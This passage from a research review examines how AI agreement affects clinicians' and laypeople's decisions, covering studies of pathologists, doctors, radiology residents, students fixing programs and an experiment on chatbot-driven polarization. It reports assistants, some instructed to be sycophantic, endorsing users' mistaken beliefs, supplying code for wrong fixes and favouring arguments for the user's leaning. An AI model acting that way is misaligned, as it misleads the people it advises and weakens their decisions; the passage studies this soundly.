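Part of that link is arithmetic. Suppose a pathologist always moves 40% of the way towards the AI's prediction. If the prediction is 10 points from the pathologist's first estimate, the final answer ends up 6 points from the prediction, and if it is 30 points away, the final answer ends up 18 points away. The final answer is closer to the prediction when the first estimate was closer, even though the pathologist gives the advice the same weight each time.

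The participants' answers fit that habit well. Each extra point between the first estimate and the prediction added 0.61 points to the distance between the prediction and the final answer, as it would for someone who always moved 39% of the way to the prediction. Rosbach and colleagues recognise the problem, so they also calculated the weights in the table. The link was about as strong when the final answer was right (0.52) as when it was badly wrong (0.49), so it does not seem to be specific to mistakes.

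The same arithmetic could explain the surprising result about time pressure. The figure fell from 0.65 without a countdown to 0.56 with one, as it would if participants moved 35% of the way to the AI's prediction when they had time and 44% when they were hurried. The greater reliance and the weaker "bias" may therefore be the same effect measured in two ways. Separate weights for hurried and unhurried answers might have shown whether they are, but the researchers did not calculate them.

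The weights are imprecise because it is hard to tell whether a participant followed the first estimate or the prediction when the two are nearly the same. The AI's weight in the close cases has a standard error of 0.17, so the gap between 0.60 and 0.43 has a standard error of roughly 0.18. The gap is no bigger than that, so it could easily be due to chance, and the paper does not report a test of it.

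The way the researchers selected cases also favours their conclusion. Suppose 40% of the cells in an image are cancerous, a pathologist first estimates 60%, and the AI estimates 42%. The case stays in the analysis if the pathologist remains near 60%, but drops out if they accept the AI's answer, because they are then right. The group whose advice was far from their first estimate therefore loses many of the people who followed good advice, which makes the AI look less influential there. In the other group, a case drops out only when the pathologist rejects both their own wrong estimate and the AI's and finds the right one.

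Even if the difference in weights is real, it may not be a bias. This AI occasionally made large errors, and a prediction far from an expert's own estimate is more likely to be one of them. An expert who cannot check the true value has good reason to discount it. Experts also have good reason to feel more confident when two separate readings agree. The higher confidence with close advice may also partly reflect easier images, because the researchers compared confidence across different cases rather than before and after the advice.

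### Doctors judging ear infections

In a smaller study for the doctoral thesis *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, Rosenbacke (2025) asked 11 doctors in Sweden to judge which of ten young children were at risk of recurrent middle-ear infections. The doctors first ranked seven risk factors and gave their own answers. They then saw an AI's answers, and finally an explanation of which risk factors had most influenced the AI. They could revise their answers after seeing each, and they described their reasoning aloud. By design, the AI was wrong about four of the children.

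| First answer and AI's answer | Cases | Right after seeing the AI's answer | Right after seeing its explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Doctor right, AI right** | 35 | 35 | 34 |
| **Doctor right, AI wrong** | 20 | 14 | 10 |
| **Doctor wrong, AI right** | 31 | 9 | 18 |
| **Doctor wrong, AI wrong** | 24 | 0 | 1 |

Doctors immediately changed about 30% of the answers that the AI contradicted, whether the AI was right or wrong, and none of the answers it agreed with. With the explanations, they corrected nine more of the mistakes that the AI had contradicted, but only one of the 24 that it shared.

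The interviews suggest why. When the AI disagreed, doctors compared its ranking of the risk factors with their own and tried to work out why they differed. When it agreed, they rarely looked again. "I don't change where I'm already correct", one doctor said, although the AI's agreement did not show that the answer was correct. Only one doctor used the explanations to revisit cases where the AI agreed, and changed two answers, one from wrong to right and the other from right to wrong.

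Rosenbacke attributes about two-thirds of all errors to false confirmation, but that count also includes cases of automation bias. The doctors ended with 47 wrong answers. In 29 of these (62%), the doctor already agreed with the AI's wrong answer before seeing the explanation. Six of those 29 doctors had started with the right answer and switched when the AI contradicted them. The other 23, or 49% of all the wrong answers, were mistakes the doctors had made on their own and kept after the AI agreed.

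Even that share depends heavily on the study's design. An AI that is wrong about 40% of patients will make many of the same mistakes as its users. All 24 false confirmations involved four children, and one child accounted for nine of them.

The study also cannot show that agreement kept the doctors from correcting themselves, because they reconsidered each answer in the same session, and with no new information most people would probably have repeated it anyway. In the melanoma study by Wies and colleagues, where at least two weeks separated the two diagnoses, physicians corrected 13% of the mistakes they shared with the AI. Some of those corrections may have come from looking at the lesion afresh. Victor Rosenbacke's bachelor's thesis, *Why Better Information Does Not Ensure Better Decisions* (2026), examined 4,905 decisions by dermatologists and likewise found that revisions were rare when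 the AI agreed. Even the most accurate quarter of the clinicians did not reliably notice mistakes they shared with it.

### Whether agreement should settle a case

Ethicists disagree about whether an AI can replace a colleague when a doctor wants a second opinion. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *AI and XAI Second Opinion*, describe two positions. Kempt and Nagel argue that a doctor needs another human opinion only if the AI's conclusion differs substantially from the doctor's. Jongsma and Sand want a second human opinion either way, since the doctor and the AI may both be wrong. Rosenbacke and colleagues would use an AI as a second opinion, but with precautions, because it is hard to detect when the AI has confirmed a doctor's mistake. They recommend that doctors reach their own decision before consulting the AI and examine its explanations critically, and that prompts remind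 doctors of this risk.

The risk of trusting agreement between a physician and an AI depends on how often the answers they agree on are wrong. In the melanoma study, physicians working alone were right 66% of the time. Their first diagnosis was right in 853 of 1,003 cases (85%) when the AI agreed with it, but in only 29% of cases when the AI disagreed. Physicians who trusted agreement were therefore relying on real evidence, and a hospital with few specialists should send them the disputed cases first. But treating agreement as final would have let through 150 wrong diagnoses, and a missed melanoma can be fatal.

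In the ear-infection study, the AI's agreement was much weaker evidence that a doctor was right. The doctors were right 50% of the time on their own and 59% of the time when the AI agreed, yet they treated its agreement as enough to make a final decision.

Clinicians may also give agreement too much weight because they overlook how similar the AI's errors are to their own. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which professional radiologists treated the AI's predictions as statistically independent of their own information. In the melanoma study, a physician who made this mistake would have expected diagnoses the AI agreed with to be right 89% of the time instead of 85%. This error is small, but it would be larger if the AI's answers depended more closely on the physician's. The radiologists also gave the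 AI's predictions too little weight overall, which would partly offset the error.

### Accepting advice and using its reasons

Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, gave mental health professionals and psychology students written cases with a mock AI system's recommendations on how to assess patients and how urgently to treat them. Participants were more likely to trust and accept a recommendation that matched their initial diagnosis. Those who claimed more expertise were especially sceptical of recommendations that did not match it.

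Acceptance is weak evidence of bias here. Someone who ignores the AI will still accept every recommendation that matches their own judgment and reject the rest. The difference in trust is more informative, because participants could have distrusted a system and still agreed with it. Bashkirova and Krpan also see an advantage in this scepticism, since practitioners who question an AI may be able to correct its mistakes.

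Clinicians can also use an AI's reasons selectively. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (2023), by Wysocki and colleagues, examined decisions about whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19 to hospital or send them home. According to Rosbach and colleagues, participants used the AI's explanations to justify what they had already decided, but did not change their decision when an explanation contradicted it. Wysocki and colleagues interviewed 23 health professionals. According to *A Pilot Study on Clinician-AI Collaboration in Diagnosing Depression from Speech* (2024), they saw such models as useful for ambiguous cases and for less experienced staff.

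The ear-infection study suggests that people are not always so stubborn, since explanations persuaded doctors to give up nine wrong answers that they had kept after seeing the AI's verdict alone. But both studies suggest that people examine an explanation less critically when it supports what they already think. This matters because a chatbot that adopts a doctor's wrong diagnosis will probably also argue for it.

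### Residents who changed only their confidence

Agreement can affect people without changing their answers. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) asked ten radiology residents to rate how suspicious 223 breasts looked on mammograms and say how confident they were. Four weeks later, the residents saw the images again, along with their own earlier ratings and the output of a commercial AI system. This output was real, whereas Dratsch and colleagues planted wrong suggestions.

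The residents changed their rating in 9.7% of 2,230 readings and changed only their confidence in another 14.6%. Across all readings, confidence rose in 372 and fell in 57. The share of readings with high confidence (4 or 5 out of 5) rose from 70% to 81%, while the share that exactly matched the rating of two experts rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%. But the residents got better at identifying breasts that the experts considered suspicious enough for a possible biopsy, placing 82% of them in that range, up from 72%.

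The researchers asked for a reason whenever a resident changed a rating or their confidence in it. Residents attributed 37% of changed ratings to an abnormality that they had overlooked and the AI had marked, but they gave that reason for only 6% of the changes in confidence alone. For 83% of those, they chose "trust in AI over initial judgment". That reason fits poorly when a resident has kept their initial judgment, but the only other option was "other/unclear", so residents who felt reassured by the AI's agreement may have picked the closest match. Cîrlig and colleagues suggest that many of these changes in confidence were "passive reassurance".

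In 200 of the 325 readings where only confidence changed, the AI had found nothing, so some residents may have taken the lack of a mark as agreement.

The study does not show whether this reassurance was harmful, because Cîrlig and colleagues do not report how often confidence rose for correct ratings and how often for wrong ones. They also had no group that read the images a second time without AI, and seeing a mammogram again alongside one's own earlier answer might raise confidence by itself.

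### If the AI had copied the clinician

Clinicians' reluctance to revisit an agreed answer probably carries over to chatbots, since they may not know whether the chatbot reached the answer independently or copied theirs. A chatbot that copies would agree more often, and its agreement would be weaker evidence that the answer is right. If the AI in the melanoma study had read each physician's first diagnosis and copied it half the time, it would have confirmed about 330 mistakes instead of 150, and agreed diagnoses would have been right 74% of the time instead of 85%. A physician who had learned from an image classifier that agreement is good evidence would then put too much trust in the chatbot's agreement.

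In the ear-infection study, doctors' accuracy rose from 50% to 57% after they saw the AI's answers and explanations. The gain was small because the AI, which was wrong about four children in ten, also led doctors to change correct answers. An AI that always agreed with the doctors would have left their accuracy at 50%, only seven points lower.

The studies may overestimate how firmly people would stick to mistakes that a chatbot had copied. When a clinician and an independent AI make the same error, the case is often a hard one that the clinician would get wrong again on a second look. A sycophantic chatbot also confirms mistakes on easier cases. Clinicians are more likely to catch those on their own, so the chatbot does extra harm if its agreement discourages a second look. None of the studies of pathologists, ear infections or residents shows how often that happens, because none had people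 reconsider their answers without AI.

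## Experiments in which the assistant was set to agree

In the studies of pathologists, ear infections and mammograms, the AI agreed with clinicians by chance, often on cases that were hard for everyone. Researchers can avoid this problem by building an assistant designed to agree and comparing it with one that isn't, on the same tasks. If they randomly assign people to the assistants, differences in the final results come from the assistant and not from the difficulty of the cases.

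### Two chatbots for the same faulty programs

Bo and colleagues recruited 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. Each student tried to repair two short programs, one that predicted which people had high incomes and another that predicted which wines were of high quality. The researchers had planted four mistakes in each program. Every student used an agreeing chatbot for one program and a correcting chatbot for the other, with 10 to 15 minutes for each. The researchers varied the order and which chatbot was paired with which program.

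Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and produced each reply in two stages:

1. One copy of the model read the student's message alongside a list of the planted mistakes and their solutions. It wrote down what the student seemed to believe and where the student seemed to be wrong.
2. Another copy received those notes, the program and the conversation, but not the solutions, and wrote the reply.

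The two chatbots differed only in their instructions for the second stage. The agreeing chatbot had to affirm the student's beliefs even when they were flawed, supply code for a wrong method if asked, and never hint at a better one. The correcting chatbot had no special instructions, because GPT-4.1 corrected misconceptions without prompting once it had a list of them. For example, if a student wanted to rescale the income data, which doesn't affect the type of model in that program, the agreeing chatbot would endorse the idea and write the code, while the correcting one would steer the student towards a real fault.

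Before the experiment, the researchers checked that the agreeing chatbot was not simply a worse one. They asked both chatbots 80 questions containing a misconception and 80 open questions, then had GPT-4o compare the replies without being told which chatbot wrote which. On the questions with a misconception, GPT-4o rated the correcting chatbot more accurate 68% of the time and the agreeing one 23%. Accuracy did not differ significantly on the open questions, and the two chatbots scored almost the same on computer science exam questions. However, a human reviewer who looked at a sample of the open questions usually found the agreeing chatbot's tone more validating there too.

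### Better programs, but not clearly better understanding

Bo and colleagues scored each repaired program on the quality of its predictions. A score of 0% meant the predictions were as good as the original program's, and 100% meant they were as good as those of a version with all the planted mistakes fixed. Students achieved 49.3% of the possible improvement with the correcting chatbot and 4.8% with the agreeing one. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with 24 students. Results with the agreeing chatbot also varied so widely that some students must have made the program worse.

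Students brought misconceptions to both chatbots at similar rates and acted on the advice about equally often. The researchers divided each session into stretches of work, each with a single goal, and called a stretch over-reliance if the chatbot confirmed a mistaken idea and the student then made a wrong change to the program. Over-reliance made up 47.4% of the work with the agreeing chatbot but 3% with the correcting one. One student received irrelevant code in reply to a mistaken question and spent several more messages trying to get it to run. "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot", the student said afterwards.

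The 47.4% reflects how the chatbot behaved more than how gullible the students were. Students can over-rely on advice only when it is bad, and the correcting chatbot gave them little bad advice.

To measure how well they understood the problem, students also rated 12 statements about the program before and after each chat, from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). Their ratings of statements they had initially misjudged moved significantly towards the truth with the correcting chatbot, but not with the agreeing one. Neither chatbot had much effect on beliefs that were right to begin with, so there is little sign that the correcting chatbot talked students out of correct ideas.

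However, the number of correct beliefs at the end did not differ significantly between the chatbots. The two results are compatible because a student who goes from 80% sure of a false statement to 10% sure has improved but is still wrong. A further analysis found that more wrong beliefs became neutral or correct with the correcting chatbot, but it treated each student's 12 answers as if they came from 12 different people, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The evidence that agreement led to worse programs is therefore stronger than the evidence that it left students with more false beliefs.

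Agreement seemed to do less damage to the beliefs of students who often used chatbots. In the statistical model, the damage was about 22 points on the confidence scale for less frequent users and 4 points for frequent ones. Bo and colleagues suggest that experience may offer some protection. But their model did not allow for the possibility that frequent users did better with both chatbots, which could produce the same pattern.

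Most students did not realise that one chatbot agreed with them more, though a few noticed differences in formatting or depth of explanation. One student got a poor result with the agreeing chatbot and blamed it on having asked uninformed questions. Students felt that the correcting chatbot offered more alternatives and that the program improved more with it, but they did not rate it significantly more helpful or reliable. One student rejected its correct warning about a fault in the income program and then gave it a lower rating for reliability, still believing the warning was wrong.

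### Why the gap is probably larger than in ordinary use

The correcting chatbot was better informed than most assistants, because its notes on the student's misconceptions came from a model that had the solutions, so the notes could hint at the right answer. An ordinary assistant would have to find the faults without that help and would sometimes miss them. The agreeing chatbot was also extreme, since its instructions forbade it to suggest alternatives. In terms of the accuracy formula, the experiment compares an adviser that copies nearly every mistake with one that copies almost none and has been helped to the right answer. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that this may have amplified the effect.

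The researchers also asked students to write down hypotheses before the chat and start from them. In pilot sessions, people who asked open questions such as "tell me what's wrong with the code" revealed little of what they believed, so the two chatbots behaved alike. The result applies to people who bring a theory to the assistant, and the effect would be weaker among people who don't. The result also comes from a small group of students at one university.

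There is some evidence of the same problem with an assistant that was not set to agree. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), people's final rankings in a survival exercise were worse when the assistant's advice repeated more of their initial mistakes, although this is only a correlation.

### Examples that fit a wrong guess

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction about examples chosen to fit a user's guess, using a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Wason gave people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to find the rule behind them by proposing other sequences. Many guessed something like "even numbers going up by two" and tested it with sequences such as 8-10-12, which always fitted because the real rule was just "increasing numbers". They never tried a sequence that could have shown their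 rule was too narrow, so they became convinced of it.

In Batista and Griffiths's version, the real rule was "three even numbers" and GPT-5.1 chose the sequences. Each of the 557 participants saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated how likely the guess was to be right. They guessed and rated again after each of two more sequences. The researchers assigned each participant to one of five versions of the AI.

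| Version of the AI | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Showed random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% |
| Showed sequences that broke the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Validated the participant enthusiastically, with no instructions about which sequences to show | 11.8% |
| Showed sequences that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Default GPT-5.1 | 5.9% |

The default model did no better than the versions the researchers had set to agree. Its users found the rule half as often as users of the enthusiastic version, although with about 100 people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance. Batista and Griffiths also report that the default model was statistically equivalent to the version that showed fitting sequences. This claim is weak because they counted any difference under 11.9 percentage points as equivalent, and only 5.9% of the default model's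 users found the rule.

The clearest contrast is that the random sequences led to five times as many discoveries as the default model. The random sequences were independent advice because the researchers drew up the list before anyone made a guess. They also led to more discoveries than sequences chosen to contradict the participant, probably because a contradicting sequence such as 2-8-14 rules out "going up by two" but still suggests that the numbers must increase, whereas five in six random triples are not in ascending order.

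As the researchers had predicted, confirming sequences led to fewer discoveries than contradicting ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. The effect on confidence was much clearer. Between the first guess and the last, confidence rose by 9.5 points out of 100 among people who saw confirming sequences and by 5.4 among users of the default model. It fell by 20.6 points among people who saw contradicting sequences and by 56.8 among those who saw random ones. Most people in the random group never found the rule, but they learned that their first idea was wrong. Nearly all users of the default model were also wrong at the end, but on average they had become slightly more confident.

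More people dropped out of the random group, perhaps because the task was frustrating. About 16% of that group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those who saw fitting sequences. These dropouts do not explain the main result, because even if the same share of the random group had failed to give a final guess, and none of them would have found the rule, the group's discovery rate would still have been about 25%.

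It is less certain that the default model was being sycophantic. It may have chosen sequences to fit each participant's guess, or it may have followed 2-4-6 with something obvious like 8-10-12 regardless of the guess. Telling these apart would require a group in which the default model chose its sequences without seeing the guess. Either way, the examples fit the participant's wrong theory and seem to support it.

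The experiment also doesn't show how well people would have done without the AI. Wason's participants, who chose their own sequences, mostly picked ones that fitted their theory, so an assistant that picks such sequences may add little to a mistake people already make. The stakes were also low, since participants received $1.10 for a task that typically took about five minutes.

### Feedback on a draft

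Setting the assistant to agree made no detectable difference to quality when people revised their own writing. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, asked 198 people to write two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. Participants wrote a first draft alone, consulted an assistant at least twice and then submitted a final version. The assistant could comment on the draft but not rewrite it. A separate AI model graded every draft from 0 to 5 without information about which assistant the writer had used or whether the draft was the first or the last.

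All four assistants ran on GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy before agreement, one was mildly sycophantic, one was strongly sycophantic, and the default had no special instructions. They differed greatly when a simulated user kept insisting on wrong answers to factual questions, as the table shows.

| Assistant | Factual accuracy after pressure from the user | Average gain from first to final draft |
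|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | 0.34 points |
| Default | 59.6% | 0.29 points |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 0.32 points |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 0.24 points |

People who used the accuracy-first assistant improved the most and those who used the strongly sycophantic one improved the least, but the differences were tiny. After adjusting for the quality of the first drafts, Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in the final grades. The experiment makes a large effect unlikely, but it doesn't rule out one that would matter relative to the average gain of only 0.30 points. Compared with the default assistant, the accuracy-first assistant could plausibly lower the final grade by as much as 0.13 points or raise it by as much as 0.18.

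Agreement might do less harm here than in the programming task for several reasons. An email can be clumsy without being wrong, and the writer may have no mistaken belief for the assistant to endorse. Even a flattering assistant can suggest a clearer sentence. Participants also had to ask for feedback twice, which made it harder to stop as soon as they heard praise. Naveed and Fain suggest that some participants may have found the emails too easy for the experiment to reveal a difference.

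Writers with the accuracy-first assistant added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with 7 for those with the mildly sycophantic one. The longer additions did not lead to detectably better emails.

### Personal conflicts and political opinions

Some of the best-known evidence on sycophancy concerns questions with no correct answer. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, some participants imagined themselves in a written conflict and read an AI's response, while others chatted with an AI about a conflict of their own. Those who dealt with a sycophantic AI became surer they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship.

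The experiments show that a single conversation with an agreeable assistant can change how sure people are and what they intend to do. This could be a serious harm, but the experiments cannot show that people made worse decisions, because some participants may have been in the right and nobody could score their answers.

Naveed and Fain found a smaller effect when 200 other people discussed policies such as a four-day working week with the same four assistants. About 37% of discussions changed the participant's opinion, with no significant difference between assistants. Participants became less confident in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first assistant and 3.6% of those with the default one. They rated the accuracy-first assistant lower for respect and satisfaction than any of the others. Making the default model more sycophantic did not raise its ratings, perhaps because it already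 agreed with users so often.

In the programming study, by contrast, students rated the correcting chatbot as highly as the agreeing one, perhaps because the correcting chatbot was friendly and could open with praise before a correction. Naveed and Fain did not vary tone separately from agreement, so their participants may have disliked either the disagreement or the way the assistant expressed it.

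### Changing sycophancy and reliance separately

Sycophancy harms people's decisions less if they give advice little weight, as with experts who resist contradiction. The table shows this for the earlier numerical estimate, in which the true value is 140, the user starts at 100, an independent adviser says 140, and a sycophantic one says 120.

| | User moves a quarter of the way | User moves three-quarters of the way |
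|---|---|---|
| **Independent adviser** | 110, an error of 30 | 130, an error of 10 |
| **Sycophantic adviser** | 105, an error of 35 | 115, an error of 25 |

Sycophancy reduces accuracy by 5 points for the cautious user and 15 for the trusting user. But the trusting user with a sycophantic adviser still does better than the cautious user with an independent one, and better than someone who gets no advice and stays at 100, which is off by 40. In this example, following a sycophantic adviser closely is harmful only if it stops the user from doing something more useful, such as looking the number up.

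A project at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy aims to test how the two factors combine. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes the plans of Sinan Aral, Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo, who focus on AI advice for economically important decisions. They distinguish *numerical sycophancy*, in which the model shifts its answer towards the user's belief, from *verbal sycophancy*, in which it flatters or reassures the user whatever the answer. After measuring both in leading models, they plan to expose people to different levels of each and measure how far their opinions move and whether their decisions improve.

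Separating the two kinds of sycophancy matters because they could have opposite effects. If a friendly tone makes people more willing to accept a correct answer, verbal sycophancy could improve decisions while numerical sycophancy makes them worse. Raux compares this to advice from a friend, which is easier to take when given kindly, though softening the message can also backfire.

The researchers intend to vary the user's side of the exchange independently of the AI's. LaMontagne says they ask participants how confident they are at the start and how far they recognise the model's sycophancy. These questions cannot isolate the effect of reliance, because people who trust an AI more may also know less about the subject. The researchers would need to change reliance directly, for example by telling a randomly chosen group of participants that the adviser has a good record. The team has not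 yet published results, so it is still unclear whether a sycophantic adviser and a trusting user are especially damaging in combination.

### What the missing no-AI group would add

Comparing an agreeable assistant with a corrective one shows how much worse users do with the agreeable one, which may be the figure that matters most to a company deciding how its assistant should behave. But showing that the agreeable assistant harms users requires a control group without AI. In the running example with 100 questions, users score 12 points lower with the agreeable assistant than with the corrective one if they keep checking their answers, and 18 points lower if its agreement makes them careless. They do worse than they would with no AI only in the second case.

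In the programming experiment, no students worked without a chatbot, so the result doesn't show whether the agreeing chatbot helped or hindered them. The 4.8% improvement with that chatbot, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, was measured against the untouched program. Novices with 15 minutes and a textbook might have fixed one of the faults, in which case the chatbot hindered them, or they might have made the program worse, in which case even the agreeing chatbot helped. Nobody in the email experiment revised a draft without AI either, so some of the improvement may have come from reading it a second time.

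How harmful an agreeable assistant appears also depends on the assistant it is compared with. An assistant that challenges people may do some good that an impartial one would not, so the difference between an agreeable assistant and a challenging one combines the harm of agreement with any benefit of being challenged. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) addresses this by comparing a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one that presents several perspectives, and some of its studies also include a challenging assistant. However, it examines people's social lives, not the accuracy of their decisions.

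The programming, rule-discovery and email experiments did not include a group without AI. Conlon and Schwardmann included one, and found that people who used an assistant set to be more sycophantic were no less accurate on questions with a correct answer than people who had no AI.

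## An experiment comparing ordinary AI advice with no AI across 30 decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether people make worse decisions after chatting with an ordinary, mildly sycophantic assistant than they do with no AI. In March 2026, 1,510 American adults each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included estimating a tax bill, forecasting a company's earnings, splitting money between savings and shares, and choosing how much to give to a stranger. Twenty-four of the 30 could affect what someone earned. The researchers took the tasks from an earlier study by other economists, so they could not pick ones that suited a particular result.

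### From a leaning to a decision

Each decision followed the same steps:

1. The participant read the task and answered two questions that checked their understanding.
2. The participant said which of two ways they were leaning. For the gift, the options were "Send little or nothing" and "Send a substantial amount".
3. The researchers randomly assigned the participant to no chat, an ordinary chat or a more sycophantic chat.
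4. Anyone assigned to a chat talked to the AI for between two and a half and four minutes. The chat opened with a ready-made message, which the participant could edit, describing the task and the participant's leaning.
5. The participant made a final decision and rated how sure they were about it.

Every participant made three or four decisions under each condition. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 and were told to be friendly and keep replies to about two sentences. The more sycophantic version had one extra instruction, to help users "feel confident in the way they're leaning".

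Two of the published conversations show how the ordinary chatbot and the more sycophantic one differed. In one task, three people each have $3 and secretly decide how much to put into a shared fund, which the researchers increase by a fifth and divide equally. One participant was leaning towards contributing little and gave these numbers to the ordinary chatbot. It calculated that each dollar would return only 40 cents to the contributor, but added that it would probably put in a moderate amount itself to help the group. The participant contributed $1.61. Another participant with the same leaning told the more sycophantic chatbot that other people had let them down before. It encouraged them to trust their instincts, and they contributed nothing.

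### How far the chatbots took the user's side

To measure sycophancy, Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 considerations that might come up across the 30 tasks and noted which choice each one favoured. They then used another model, Claude Sonnet 4, to identify which considerations the chatbot had raised in about 10,000 conversations. On average, 62% of the considerations that the ordinary chatbot raised favoured the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version.

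Those percentages alone do not prove sycophancy, because there may be more good arguments for one choice than for the other. The researchers therefore checked whether the same consideration came up more often when it supported the user's leaning. In ordinary chats, a typical consideration came up about 40% of the time when it supported the user's leaning and 26% when it opposed it. In the more sycophantic chats, the figures were 45% and 15%. The paper reports gaps of 29 and 59 percentage points, twice the typical gap, because it adds the gap for arguments on one side of a choice to the gap for arguments on the other.

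The extra instruction made the chatbot give supporting points slightly more often and opposing points much less often.

Four research assistants also rated 160 of the conversations. They agreed with Claude 79% of the time, and with each other 73% of the time, about whether a consideration had come up, so the automated ratings seem reasonable. However, the measure gives every point equal weight. A chatbot that gives three weak reasons for a wrong answer and one decisive reason against it would count as sycophantic, even though it has told the user what they need to know.

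The researchers also sent the opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, and every model gave more supporting points than opposing ones. About 65% of them were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and none was as sycophantic as the other version. Sycophancy has shown no clear upward trend since 2024.

### Measuring movement away from a leaning

Most of the 30 decisions have no correct answer, so the researchers measured *polarization*, the difference between the average choices of people who leaned one way and people who leaned the other. Polarization rises if a chatbot pushes people further in the direction they already favoured and falls if it pulls them back.

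Suppose that without AI, people who lean towards a generous gift send $2.00 on average and people who lean towards a small one send $0.80. Polarization is $1.20. If the averages after a chat are $1.90 and $0.90, polarization has fallen to $1.00.

The researchers estimated this change with a regression:

choice = *α* + *β*₀ × LeanUp + *β*₁ × Chat × LeanUp + *β*₂ × Chat × LeanDown + error

LeanUp is 1 for people leaning towards the higher option and 0 for everyone else, LeanDown is the reverse, and Chat is 1 for people who talked to the AI. So *β*₁ is the effect of the chat on people leaning up, and *β*₂ is its effect on people leaning down. The change in polarization is *β*₁ − *β*₂. In the gift example, *β*₁ is −$0.10 and *β*₂ is +$0.10, so the change is −$0.20.

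To combine dollars, percentages and hours, the researchers expressed every choice in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers to a task vary. Participants stated their leaning before they were randomly assigned, so the chat could not have influenced it.

### Smaller gaps and fewer errors

The table compares each kind of chat with the no-AI control. All figures are in standard deviations.

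| Change compared with no AI | Ordinary chat | More sycophantic chat |
|---|---|---|
| **Polarization of choices** | −0.22 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| **Size of errors on objective tasks** | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| **Size of errors, adjusted for task and person** | −0.12 | −0.04 (not significant) |
| **Certainty about the final answer, objective tasks** | +0.16 | +0.17 |
| **Certainty about the final answer, other tasks** | +0.13 | +0.20 |
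| **Polarization of confidence** | −0.07 | +0.12 |

Without AI, the two groups' choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chat reduced that gap by about a fifth, and both groups moved towards each other by similar amounts. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, and in ten of them the change was at least marginally significant. It widened at that level of significance in only one task, pricing two bags of coffee, and one such result among 30 tasks could easily be due to chance. The effect did not differ significantly between moral and non-moral tasks, or between tasks with and without a correct answer.

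On the seven tasks that had a correct answer, the ordinary chat made errors 0.12 standard deviations smaller. This is a modest gain, roughly enough to move someone from 50th to 45th place among 100 people ranked from smallest error to largest.

The benefit of the more sycophantic chat is less clear. In a simple comparison, it reduced errors almost as much as the ordinary chat. After adjustment for differences between tasks and people, the reduction was only 0.04, and the data are compatible with anything from a reduction of 0.14 to an increase of 0.05. In both analyses, the difference between the two chatbots could be due to chance. The sycophantic version appears to have helped less, but there is no sign that it made people less accurate than having no AI.

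Participants also rated how sure they were that the best answer lay above a certain cut-off rather than below it. After the more sycophantic chat, people on each side became surer of the direction they had first favoured, even though their choices had not moved further that way. Conlon and Schwardmann emphasise the result for choices, but the result for confidence matters to anyone worried that an assistant's agreement discourages people from checking.

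The averages also combine two models that responded differently to the extra instruction. With GPT-4o, polarization fell by 0.17 in ordinary chats and by 0.12 in sycophantic ones, so the instruction made little difference. With GPT-5.2, it fell by 0.26 in ordinary chats but rose by a statistically insignificant 0.05 in sycophantic ones. The newer model reduced polarization at least as much by default, but its effect depended much more on its developer's instructions.

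Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, but by less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. They did not ask for AI help mainly on tasks where it increased polarization. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their leanings after an ordinary chat than people who used it less, so frequent users do not seem especially vulnerable.

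### What researchers had expected

Before publishing, Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers, mainly in economics, psychology and computer science. About 85% correctly predicted that the ordinary chatbot would be sycophantic, and 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would increase polarization in people's choices. Polarization fell instead, and only 10% of the researchers had expected a fall that large.

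Most of these experts were wrong about the direction of the effect, but they had not expected a large one. The 110 who then forecast results for individual tasks predicted an average rise of 0.08 standard deviations.

Some of the experts who did expect polarization to fall thought that obvious flattery would make people suspicious and drive them away from their first idea. Just six of the 249 predicted the pattern the experiment found, in which a sycophantic chatbot reduced polarization even though sycophancy itself increased it.

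### Why a slanted adviser can still help

Conlon and Schwardmann think the ordinary chatbot's useful content outweighed its slant. Someone leaning towards a choice has probably already thought of the main reasons for it, so a supporting point adds little, while a single opposing point may be new to them and count for more. The researchers also suggest that a little flattery may make people more willing to listen, and that users may have learned to discount a chatbot's enthusiasm, as employers discount good grades from a school that gives everyone an A.

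The improvement in accuracy supports this explanation, because a chatbot that only repeated people's leanings would probably not reduce their errors. The content of the conversations also predicted how closely people stuck to their leaning better than the tone did. The share of supporting points was the best predictor, and flattery was the worst. These are only correlations, and a person who sounds determined may both draw more support from the chatbot and be less likely to change their mind.

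The researchers considered several other explanations:

- **People ignore sycophancy.** If they did, the two chatbots would have had the same effect on choices, but the more sycophantic one reduced polarization far less.
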